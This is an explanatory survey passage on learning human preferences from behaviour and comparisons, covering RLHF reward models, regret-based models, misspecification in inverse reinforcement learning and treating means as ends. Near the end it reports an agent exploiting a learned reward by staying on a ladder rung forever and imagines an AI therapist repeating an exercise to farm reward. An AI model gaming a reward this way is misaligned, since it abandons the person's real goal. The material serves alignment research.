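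Looking only a short way ahead doesn't reliably help either. It can rule out influence that takes many steps or brings reward slowly, as with Bob. But clickbait brings reward at once and loses a website its readers' trust later, so a system that looks further ahead is more likely to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues count Evans and colleagues' correction for hyperbolic discounting as a privileged reward, because it treats the person's undiscounted reward as the right one. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* suggests a milder role for the machine, as an adviser that helps people correct their own inconsistencies.

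#### What the numbers leave out

The formal description may not be enough to determine whether the system's influence on Bob is bad. Carroll and colleagues note that the numbers in Bob's example also fit a story in which the influence seems good. Suppose the system offers Bob piano lessons, which he dislikes at first and then comes to love. Few people would object, though the rewards and transitions are the same. In the original story, we object to how Bob's mind was changed and what he came to believe, and neither is in the rewards.

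Adding up Bob's rewards from before and after the change also assumes that they have the same units. We can't infer this from his preferences, because each vNM utility function has its own arbitrary scale. If we chose to count his original objections three times as heavily, converting him would give a higher total from the fifth step onward instead of the third. As long as each later step has some positive weight, a long enough future outweighs the original objection.

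Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive notion of the best policy when tastes change. But they are cautiously optimistic, because people can, without a theory, help friends whose wishes change, and machines might make similarly acceptable compromises.

Pitis offers one such compromise for tastes that change by themselves. If the procrastinator sticks to the first day's plan for ever, their first-day self dictates to all their later selves, and if they start afresh every day, they never get round to working. They can instead use a moving average of their past and present weights, where a number η between 0 and 1 sets how slowly the past weights fade.

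Pitis tried this on a procrastinator whose tastes shift over ten days, from wanting to play every day to wanting to play occasionally. With η = 0, the person plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635 by their first-day preferences. With η = 1, they play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.200. With η = 0.9, they play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. This last plan achieves 97 percent of the value possible by their first-day preferences and still lets them play later. But the person's choices don't determine η, so someone has to decide how much weight past preferences should get.

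## Asking people to compare outcomes instead of watching them act

An observer who can't work out what someone wants by watching them can ask them instead. The usual way is to show the person two short stretches of behaviour, often by a robot or a computer program, and ask which is better. This also works for tasks that most people can recognise but not perform, such as steering a one-legged robot through a backflip.

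Comparisons seem closer than demonstrations to the vNM theorem, which starts from a person's ranking of outcomes. Someone choosing between two doors ranks only the actions available from one state, and the observer has to infer what they expected to happen next. Someone comparing two stretches of behavior sees what happens in each, and the stretches can start from any state. But researchers still need a model of how people judge what they see, and the standard model again assumes that people judge each stretch by its sum of fixed rewards.

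### The standard model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The person could prefer one clip, call them equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. A neural network then learned a reward that made the answers as probable as possible under this rule:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

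Here R is the sum of the rewards in a clip. This is the soft-max choice rule applied to clips instead of actions, also called the logistic or Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues do not discount the sum, which they say one could interpret as the person not caring when things happen within the clip. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so even a far worse clip should win 5 percent of comparisons.

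The robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes summed reward as still the most common model, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) also calls it common.

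If people do judge clips by their summed reward, comparisons can settle questions that behaviour can't. Three rewards explained equally well why the person in the lunch example usually took the left door: a taste for noodles, a liking for going left, and a strange reward that made the salad bar very valuable. Suppose we show the person two one-day clips. They leave by the left door in both, but have noodles in one and salad in the other. They would prefer the noodle clip 73 percent of the time if they have a taste for noodles, 50 percent if they like going left, and almost never if they have the strange reward. A choice between doors can't separate the three, because both doors are in the same bar. An observer could also ask whether someone prefers a particular lunch to a particular dinner, which the person's choice of dishes at each meal wouldn't reveal.

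When people compare clips of equal length, we can't tell from their answers whether the same amount has been added to every reward, because this raises both clips' totals equally. The addition is harmless if the task never ends, but Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that it matters when a task can end. A robot with a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal should hurry. If we add 2 to each step's reward, it becomes +1 and the robot should avoid the goal forever, yet the model predicts the same answers from people.

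Knox and colleagues deal with this by including clips that continue after the task has ended and setting the reward for that time to 0. This works much like the economists' anchor action and has a similar weakness. If finishing one task frees the robot to start another, the person may not value the time after the end at 0.

### What follows the clip

A clip also ends while the person is in the middle of something. Suppose noodle lunches now come from a prepaid card that never expires. Each noodle lunch is worth 1, a salad is worth 0, and there is no discounting, so a card with five noodle lunches left is worth 5.

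- Clip A starts with three lunches on the card. The person has noodles on all three days and uses up the card.
- Clip B starts with seven lunches on the card. The person has noodles on two days and salad on the third, and ends with five left.

Clip A has a summed reward of 3 and clip B has 2, so the standard model predicts that people prefer A 73 percent of the time. But someone imagining themselves in each clip would probably count the lunches still on the card. Clip B is then worth 2 + 5 = 7 while A stays at 3, and the same logistic rule predicts that they prefer A only 2 percent of the time.

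Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by their regret, which is how much worse the decisions were than the best ones available. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the state value under the best policy. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. When every action has a certain outcome, this simplifies to

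regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)]

Clip A's regret is 3 − (3 + 0) = 0, and clip B's is 7 − (2 + 5) = 0. The person wasted no lunches in either clip, so this model predicts an even split. If the card in clip A had started with eight lunches and the person had thrown it away after the third, the regret would be 5, and people should almost always prefer B.

| What people judge by | Score of clip A | Score of clip B | Chance of preferring A |
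|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Regret, with the sign reversed | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Summed reward plus what follows | 3 | 7 | 2% |

Which model is right may depend on how we ask the question. People asked "Which person would you rather be?" may count the lunches left on the card, while people asked "Who decided better?" may judge by regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that their training and how the choice is shown on screen influence which one they judge.

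#### A test with people

Knox and colleagues tested summed reward and regret on workers recruited online. The workers learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move on an ordinary road cost $1. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable answers.

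The researchers scored each model by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, so a lower loss is better. Guessing has a loss of 0.69, while the summed reward model had 0.62 and the regret model had 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 percent for the actual answer. The regret model therefore predicted people's answers better than the summed reward model, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

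Another result gave more direct evidence that people look beyond the clip. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the one in which the van's position improved more from start to end.

The researchers then learned rewards from the answers. With roughly 180 answers or more, both models led to a nearly optimal driving policy. With about 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The summed-reward model did this well only after the researchers collected a second batch of answers designed to improve its performance. With the first batch, it had led to policies worse than moving at random.

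The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, so leaving out the participants who understood the task least may have favoured it. The participants had also learned what everything was worth in dollars. This let the researchers compare the models using a known reward, but the experiment therefore tested how people judge clips, not what they want.

#### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

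If people judge by regret and an observer assumes that they judge by summed reward, the observer will infer advantages and mistake them for rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explain why this often goes unnoticed. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so if we treat advantages as rewards, the best possible return from any state is also 0. A machine can then find the best action by choosing the one with the highest immediate reward, and the policies that were optimal for the true reward are still optimal. This may explain why the standard model trains machines so well even though it describes human judgment poorly.

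In the lunch example, the advantages at both bars are 0 for the left door and −0.9 for the right door. Apart from a constant, these are the same as the liking for going left that led to the wrong prediction when the builder swapped what was behind the doors. An observer who learned the advantages from comparisons would make the same mistake. When a machine uses estimated advantages as rewards, errors in the estimates can also make it seek or avoid the end of a task.

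Using the correct regret model doesn't fully solve the problem. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret can recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the person's own. They call this identifying the reward, but it is weaker than identifying it up to a constant. Potential shaping leaves advantages unchanged, so no comparison by regret can detect it. For example, someone who loves noodles and someone who loves going left have the same advantages at both doors, so they would judge every pair of clips alike. Under the regret model, the three rewards that the one-day clips seemed able to separate all predict an even split, because leaving by the left door is the best decision in both clips.

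How much comparisons add to watching someone act therefore depends on how people make them. Comparisons identify the reward up to a constant if people judge by summed reward, but if people judge by regret, comparisons leave one number per state undetermined, just as behaviour does.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Regret also requires people to know how good each state is. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example where this fails. A person wants a robot to reach treasure quickly, and each move has a reward of −1. In one clip, the robot makes one move to the left edge of a grid. In the other, it makes two moves towards the treasure by the ordinary route. Someone who believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right will prefer the first clip, because it seems to leave the robot close to the treasure.

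If this belief is false and the observer assumes that the person knows how the grid works, the observer will conclude that the person likes the robot to go left. Marklund and Van Roy instead model the person as scoring a clip by

sum of rewards + V(end)

where V is the person's own estimate of what follows, right or wrong. The observer learns the reward and V from the same answers. In the example, the mistaken belief raises V at the left edge and leaves the reward for reaching the treasure unchanged. A machine can then pursue the person's goal using its own, better knowledge of the grid.

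To see how the answers separate the two, suppose we add potential shaping to the reward. The sum for a clip changes by Φ(end) − Φ(start). The observer could cancel Φ(end) by subtracting it from V, but Φ(start) would remain, so comparisons reveal the shaping only if the clips start in different states. If both clips end in the same state, V cancels and the person's beliefs about the future don't affect the answer. The one-day clips of noodles and salad meet both conditions because they start in different bars and both end at the noodle bar.

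Marklund and Van Roy tested this on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both. When the clips being compared were three states long and never ended in the same state, it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. At 50 comparisons each, that would take 300 people. It took fewer comparisons when the clips ended in the same state.

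The next table shows what an observer with unlimited answers could recover, according to Marklund and Van Roy. "Yes" means the recovered reward agrees with the person's goals.

| How the person judges | Observer assumes summed reward | Observer assumes regret | Observer assumes summed reward plus the person's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
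| Summed reward plus their own estimate | No | No | Yes |

In the middle row, even correct beliefs guarantee agreement only in the present environment, because the observer may have recovered an advantage rather than a reward. There is some evidence that people don't judge in the way the last column assumes, although it looks like the safest choice. Knox and colleagues also tried a model that adds the value of the final state to the sum of rewards, and it never learned better rewards from their participants' answers than the regret model did. Since the two models differ only in the value of the starting state, people may take account of that too. Marklund and Van Roy say their model could include it.

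They also cite Christiano and colleagues' results as evidence that people anticipate later rewards. In some robotics tasks, a learned reward trained the machine slightly better than the true one, perhaps because it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. But that reward was learned from 1,400 answers given by a program that added up the true rewards, so the result isn't evidence about people. The racing game Enduro, from the same experiments, is a better example. Human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the machine they trained outperformed one trained on the game's own score.

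Marklund and Van Roy prove that under two axioms, the reward they recover correctly ranks gambles over endless histories. The first is that some fixed reward, added up over time, represents the person's ranking of those gambles. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the gamble they imagine following from it. The theorem therefore shows how to find such a reward if there is one, but it gives no reason to think that a particular person has one. For example, someone whose utility is the square root of their total pay does not.

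### Reward models for language models

Chatbot developers have used the same method to train language models, and they call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score them. The developers then train the language model to produce replies with high scores. According to Knox and colleagues, the early versions of ChatGPT and Llama 2 both relied on the logistic model with summed reward.

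Each clip here is one reply long, so the sum has only one term. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is a whole reply. The assumption that reward depends only on the present state is therefore quite weak. Someone who enjoys a joke once but not three times doesn't violate it, because the earlier jokes are in the state. In contrast, the rewards in Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks depended only on the current observation and action, and the rewards in their Atari games depended only on the last four frames.

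A state that contains a whole long conversation almost never comes up twice. The reward model has to generalise from conversations that it treats as similar, so the developers still rely on an assumption about which differences matter. The state also excludes earlier conversations. If someone asks for a dinner recipe in a new conversation every week and wants some variety, no score for single replies can represent that preference.

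It is also unclear whether the scores are rewards. Suppose a person describes a problem vaguely, and one reply guesses what they mean while another asks a question. Someone who prefers the question probably does so because the rest of the conversation will go better, so its score already includes some of the value of later replies. Knox and colleagues note that developers treated each reply as a separate problem, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. This is hard to justify for a chatbot if the scores are rewards, but it doesn't change which reply is best if they are advantages. Training is the same under both interpretations, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other.

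#### One score for everyone

Reward models usually keep the assumption that a person's preferences stay fixed over time, and extend it to treat different people's preferences as the same. In the basic method, one function has to fit every comparison, whoever made it and whenever they made it. Knox and colleagues pooled their participants' answers, but they call it a "convenient-but-flawed assumption" that different people's preferences can simply be combined.

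Suppose half of the people comparing replies prefer a short reply to a long one 90 percent of the time, and the other half do so only 20 percent of the time. A reward model trained only on the first group's answers would score the short reply 2.2 higher than the long one, and a model trained only on the second group's would score it 1.4 lower. Together, the two groups choose the short reply 55 percent of the time, so a model trained on all the answers would score it 0.2 higher. Someone who saw only that small difference could wrongly conclude that nobody cared much about length.

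Pooling can also destroy the ranking altogether. Suppose there are equal numbers of three kinds of labeller:

- Some rank reply A above B and B above C.
- Some rank B above C and C above A.
- Some rank C above A and A above B.

Each labeller's answers are consistent and transitive, but two thirds of the labellers prefer reply A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The pooled answers therefore violate the vNM axiom of transitivity, and no set of scores can reproduce them. The best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

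Disagreement between people may also make their comparisons less useful than simulated ones. On most of the Atari games Christiano and colleagues tested, agents trained on human comparisons did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of comparisons from a program. Often they did about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer of the program's comparisons. Possible reasons the researchers give include human error and inconsistency between people labelling the same run.

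An observer can repeat some questions to separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within each person. If two labellers disagree but each gives the same answer a month later, they have different tastes. If each often changes their answer within a few minutes, the difference between the replies is probably small or hard to judge. If their answers are steady within each session but differ between sessions, their tastes may have changed, as with the students in Halevy's experiment. Repeating a tenth of the questions adds only a tenth to the labelling work.

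### Comparing gambles

None of these models can learn a person's attitude to risk from comparisons between certain outcomes. Knox and colleagues show the problem with a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. Anyone shown clips of the results will prefer the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But someone who wants the highest average outcome should take the risk only if the win is worth 11.

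When people sometimes make mistakes, the standard model tries to infer how much better one outcome is than another from how often they do. This can fail even if the model is right. Knox and colleagues tested it on small grids where entering a risky square had an even chance of a gain or a loss. With a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 50, simulated judges who followed the model's own rule chose the better result almost every time, so their answers showed little more than how the results ranked. The summed-reward model didn't lead to a nearly optimal policy on any of the ten grids.

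Judgements from simulated judges who used regret led to nearly optimal policies on all ten grids, because these judges evaluated the decision to take the risk rather than its result. They prefer a clip of someone who sensibly took the risk and lost to one of someone who played safe. Knox and colleagues conclude that such judgements can reveal a utility that explains risky choices. However, if people judge without error, each judgement shows only which side of a threshold they are on. In the earlier example, we would learn that the win was worth more than 10, but not whether it was worth 11 or 1,000.

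The more direct solution is the standard gamble, which makes one of the options a gamble and varies its odds. This procedure gave the week of alternating lunches a utility of 0.7. To measure the utility of $100 in total pay over two days, we can offer either $100 for certain or a gamble between $200 and nothing, starting with even odds. We then set each new chance of $200 halfway between the highest chance the person has refused and the lowest chance they have accepted, so each answer halves the remaining range.

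The person with the square-root utility refuses the gamble at 50 percent, accepts it at 75, and refuses it at 62.5 and about 69. After ten questions, the observer has narrowed the probability at which this person switches to a range about a tenth of a percentage point wide that contains 70.7 percent. Someone who cares only about their average payoff would switch at 50 percent, even though both people rank certain amounts in the same order. The observer can learn a person's attitude to risk from these questions without setting up the many different environments that demonstrations would require.

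Real people won't switch at exactly the same point each time, so an observer should repeat the questions near the switching point. The observer can also check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a person's answers give one outcome a utility of 0.7 and another 0.4. If the observer then offers the first outcome for certain against a gamble between the best outcome and the second, the person should switch when the chance of the best outcome is 50 percent, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If they switch only at 80 percent, they aren't following the vNM axioms, and the numbers from the first two gambles don't form a utility function.

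#### Replacing chance with time

Marklund and Van Roy argue that their method doesn't need gambles, because long histories can replace them. Suppose someone is indifferent between soup every day and a repeating pattern of one day of noodles and two of salad. If their preferences come from a sum of fixed rewards, the reward for soup must be a third of the way from the reward for salad to the reward for noodles, because the pattern contains noodles a third of the time. They must then also be indifferent between soup forever and a single gamble that gives a one-in-three chance of noodles forever and otherwise salad forever.

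But someone could accept the pattern and refuse the draw, because the pattern guarantees some noodles and the draw will probably leave them with none. Replacing chance with time therefore works only for people who satisfy Marklund and Van Roy's first axiom. An observer can test this by offering a person a choice between the pattern and soup, and then between the draw and soup.

#### How many questions to ask

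Standard gambles alone become impractical when there are many possible histories. Two weeks of daily lunches at two bars have 16,384 possible histories, and measuring them all at ten questions each would take more than 160,000 questions. If the person cares only about how many of the lunches are noodles, there are 15 possible totals. Two of these are the end points, which need no questions, so 130 questions are enough for the rest.

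Ordinary comparisons are easy to answer and can cover many different histories, so an observer could use them to find out which features of a history matter. The standard gambles can then measure utility over those features. Some gambles should also use different histories with the same features. If a person's break-even probability changes when the noodle lunches come in a row, the total number of noodle lunches isn't enough to describe what they care about.

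## Judging whether a recovered reward is the person's utility function

With enough data on a person's behaviour, comparisons and gambles, an observer can usually find a reward function that fits. A good fit is weak evidence that the function describes what the person wants, because wrong rewards can fit just as well. In the lunch example, log π reproduced the person's choices perfectly while describing someone who just likes going left. Passing checks that a wrong reward would probably fail is better evidence.

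### Four checks

The easiest check is whether the data could have contradicted the model. If the reward can depend on the action, every soft-max policy has a reward that fits it, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model. A state-based reward can fail to fit because it has fewer unknowns. With n states and k actions, the policy supplies n(k − 1) equations, but there are at most n − 1 unknown differences between state values. That leaves at least n(k − 2) + 1 equations that the person's choices could have violated, which is one for the two bars and 31 for a problem with ten states and five actions. A wrong model can still pass if the dataset is small. Suppose someone goes left 71 percent of the time at one bar and 80 percent at the other, which no state-based reward fits. With 100 visits to each bar, a standard test would miss the difference about two times in three.

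If the model passes, the observer can use it to predict choices in a changed environment. Swapping the doors separated three rewards that had all fitted perfectly. If the person likes noodles, their choices at 20 lunches after the swap will typically be about 2,000 times as probable under a reward for noodles as under a reward for the left door. But a successful prediction tests only what the change affects. One of the rewards that fitted the variety-seeker's choices would have passed the swap test and then failed badly on the last lunch of the series.

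This check is hard to run when a change has no precedent. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences about cars and then simulated different taxes. In the simulations, cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel made most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. But the tax on new cars had hardly varied before, so the researchers had few past changes to test the model on.

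The observer can also estimate the reward again from another month's data. Rewards inferred from soft-max choices are in units of σ, so it is better to compare ratios than sizes. Suppose the fitted values of noodles, soup and salad are 3, 1 and 0 in January and 1.5, 0.5 and 0 in June. Soup is a third of the way from salad to noodles both times. The person may care less about lunch in June or may be choosing more carelessly, and we can't tell which from these choices. If soup were two thirds of the way up in June, a change in carelessness alone couldn't explain it. But agreement between the two months doesn't prove that the reward is right, because a wrong assumption about the discount factor would distort both estimates in the same way.

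Only gambles test whether the reward gives a vNM utility. Suppose a noodle lunch is worth 1, a salad lunch is worth 0 and γ is 0.9. A week of noodles then has a return of 5.22, and a week that alternates, starting with noodles, has a return of 3.00, or 57 percent as much. If these returns are the person's vNM utilities, the person should be indifferent between the alternating week and a gamble with a 57 percent chance of noodles all week and a 43 percent chance of salad all week. The person in the first example of a standard gamble wanted at least a 70 percent chance of noodles. To find out why, the observer can repeat the question with a week that has the same four noodle lunches in a row. If the chance the person requires falls, they like variety. If it doesn't, they are probably cautious about gambles, and the reward could be a good guide to their daily choices without being their utility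 function.

### When the observer's model of behaviour is wrong

No simple model of how rewards lead to choices describes people exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mistakes in an observer's model are tolerable. They treat a model of behaviour as a rule that turns a reward into a policy. The person uses one rule, g, and the observer assumes another, f. If the person's reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward R′ such that f(R′) = g(R).

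The observer's model is "robust" to the mistake if R′ is equivalent to R whatever the person's reward is. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

They also distinguish two versions of the soft-max rule. In the Boltzmann version, people value each action as if they will choose perfectly from then on. In the maximum causal entropy version, which the lunch example used, people allow for the randomness of their later choices.

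| Observer's model | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann | The person follows any rule that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | The person follows the same rule with a different σ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | The person follows the same rule with a different σ |

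For example, suppose someone takes the better door 90 percent of the time, no matter how little is at stake. An observer with a Boltzmann model will estimate the gap between the doors at 2.2σ, whether the person loves noodles or barely prefers them. The observer will correctly conclude that noodles are better but may be wrong about whether they are worth a ten-minute queue.

#### A discount factor that is slightly off

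A wrong value of σ is harmless because it only changes the scale of the reward. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor γ is wrong by any amount, none of the standard models guarantees even the right optimal policies, except where actions don't affect what happens next. The same is true if the observer has the wrong transition probabilities.

The reason is potential shaping. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. Many rewards fit the person's behaviour, and the observer might pick one that includes a penalty of 890 for going to the salad bar and a bonus of 1,000 for being there the next day. At 0.89, the two cancel. At 0.9, the discounted bonus is worth 900, so going to the salad bar gains 10, which is much more than the reward for the person's taste for noodles. A machine that maximised this reward with the person's real discount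 factor would send them to the salad bar every day.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far a recovered reward is from the true one. The measure is half the distance between the two rewards after removing everything that never affects the ranking of policies, such as shaping and scale. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in exactly the opposite order. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a distance of 0.5 means roughly that the rewards are unrelated. If an observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor γ or the transition probabilities, they can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

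Small errors in the observed policy can do even more damage by this measure. Someone who values noodles at 0.01 more than salad will go left 50.2 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite taste will go left 49.8 percent of the time. The distance between their rewards is 1, yet an observer would need about 200,000 visits to tell them apart reliably. Confusing these two people would reduce either one's reward by only 0.01 per lunch, but the measure doesn't reflect this because it leaves out scale.

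#### How much the worst case matters

These theorems concern the worst case, so a single pair of rewards is enough to stop a model from counting as robust, even if it does well on all the others. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding implausible rewards may help, and in the lunch example it does. A reward with terms of 890 and 1,000 is an implausible explanation for a taste worth 1, and an observer who prefers small rewards would never choose it. If the reward depends only on the bar, a wrong discount factor just stretches the gap between noodles and salad. But restricting the rewards isn't always enough. In Giwa and Lee's simulation, assuming the wrong discount factor reversed the inferred preference.

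Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also find that small, maliciously chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward, but they identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of behaviour, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound. Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and requires a technical condition that may not hold in typical cases. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between two rewards, because two tiny rewards can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

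Neither result shows how large the errors are in practice, so simulations are useful. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares the effects of biases when the observer knows about them and when the observer assumes Boltzmann choice instead. Making the wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases did. In one example, a person who plans only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one.

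An observer can also be wrong about what the options were. If the noodle bar closes on Sundays and the observer doesn't know, they will take the person's Sunday salads as evidence of a preference for salad. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, find that some mistakes of this kind do no harm on average, while others lead a machine to infer the opposite of the truth.

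### Behaviour doesn't reveal how rational someone is

All four checks assume that people mostly choose what they prefer. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour.

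Suppose someone always chooses the door with noodles behind it over the door with salad. They may love noodles and choose well, or they may love salad and always do what is worst for themselves. Swapping the doors wouldn't tell us which, because both people would follow the noodles. Offering gambles wouldn't either, because the salad lover would always pick the gamble that is worse for them, which is the one a noodle lover would pick. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

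#### Why simplicity doesn't help

The obvious reply is that a self-defeating salad lover is a needlessly complicated explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. They then show how to build three absurd explanations from any policy with only a few extra instructions:

- The person values nothing, and their planner produces the policy whatever the reward is.
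- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do in each state and 0 for anything else, and their planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing what they do and 0 for anything else, and their planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. These three are therefore all close to the minimum length. Even if the shortest description of the policy goes through the person's real reward, the real explanation is shorter than the others by at most the few instructions it takes to build them from it. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish the real reward from its opposite, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner takes very little code.

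Mindermann and Armstrong argue, but don't prove, that the real explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. A full account of what someone wants and where they go wrong therefore includes judgements that we can't infer from their behaviour.

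If a machine acting for the person can't rule out any reward, then for every policy it could follow, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice of policy could lose.

#### Replies

One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some languages the right explanation is very short. Mindermann and Armstrong respond by considering only languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. This restriction seems fair, since a language designed to make the right explanation short would already contain that explanation.

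They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about when somebody else is making a mistake. A fairly weak assumption, that people usually get what they like when the choice is easy and they know the facts, rules out the most absurd cases, such as the self-defeating salad lover. Less absurd cases are harder. Evans and colleagues, for example, made a more disputable normative assumption when they treated hyperbolic discounting as a bias.

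Another approach is to learn people's biases from data. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credits Rohin Shah and colleagues with pioneering this in 2019. For example, an observer could pay people to earn as many points as possible in a game, learn how their choices differ from the best ones, and use this to interpret their choices about lunch. The observer would have to assume that the players were trying to earn points and that they make the same kinds of mistake about lunch. Mindermann and Armstrong also describe an early method that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. They call it promising, though it works only if the person is not too far from rational.

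### When a machine treats means as ends

Even if people choose sensibly, an observer can mistake something they value as a means for something they value in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she prefers their taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she chose them for her health.

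It might seem that rewarding the means would do little harm, since people who pursue the means usually reach the end. Marklund and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong with an MDP that has three states:

- A common state with a reward of 0. Each day the machine tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε.
- A means, with a reward of −1. The machine can stay there or move on to the goal.
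- A goal, with a large reward M. The machine then returns to the common state.

The person wants the highest average reward. Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. If the machine always tries to move on, a full cycle takes 102 days on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a day. Now suppose an observer correctly estimates the rewards for the common state and the goal but assigns the means a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under this estimate, always moving on earns 101 in 102 days, or about 0.99 a day, while staying at the means forever earns 1 a day. The machine therefore stays at the means, where it earns −1 a day by the person's own reward, the lowest possible average.

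This mistake is easy to make because the means is one step from the goal and so has a high state value. Marklund and colleagues describe an inferred reward as a mixture of the true reward and the state value. With the numbers above, just over 2 percent state value in the mixture is enough to make the machine stay at the means. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of mixing, the machine will stay there if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

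The usual way of learning from comparisons can cause this mixing. Suppose people see two possible next steps from the same state and judge each by its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The immediate reward is the same for both, so their judgment depends only on the values of the next states. An observer who assumes that people judge by summed reward will then mistake these values for rewards. With longer clips, the observer will learn a mixture of rewards and state values. Mistaking state values for rewards is worse than mistaking advantages for rewards, which leaves the best policies unchanged if the estimates are exact.

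#### Where this could happen

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments where states with a high reward are hard to revisit and the machine can revisit, without limit, other states that have a high value but a poor reward. They point to a machine that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and finishing the level ends the game. The learned reward gave credit for being near the key, so the machine stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

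They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. If a learned reward counts each minute of resistance, and treatment stops when the patient recovers, the AI could get more reward by repeating the first exercise forever.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the therapist is hypothetical. Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this particular problem, but they worry that the machine might then find another means to pursue. Before fully training a machine, an observer could check for the problem by showing people a long clip of a machine staying at the means. People who approved of one step towards the goal would be unlikely to approve of the machine spending a hundred days next to it.

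### Predictions that survive an unknown reward

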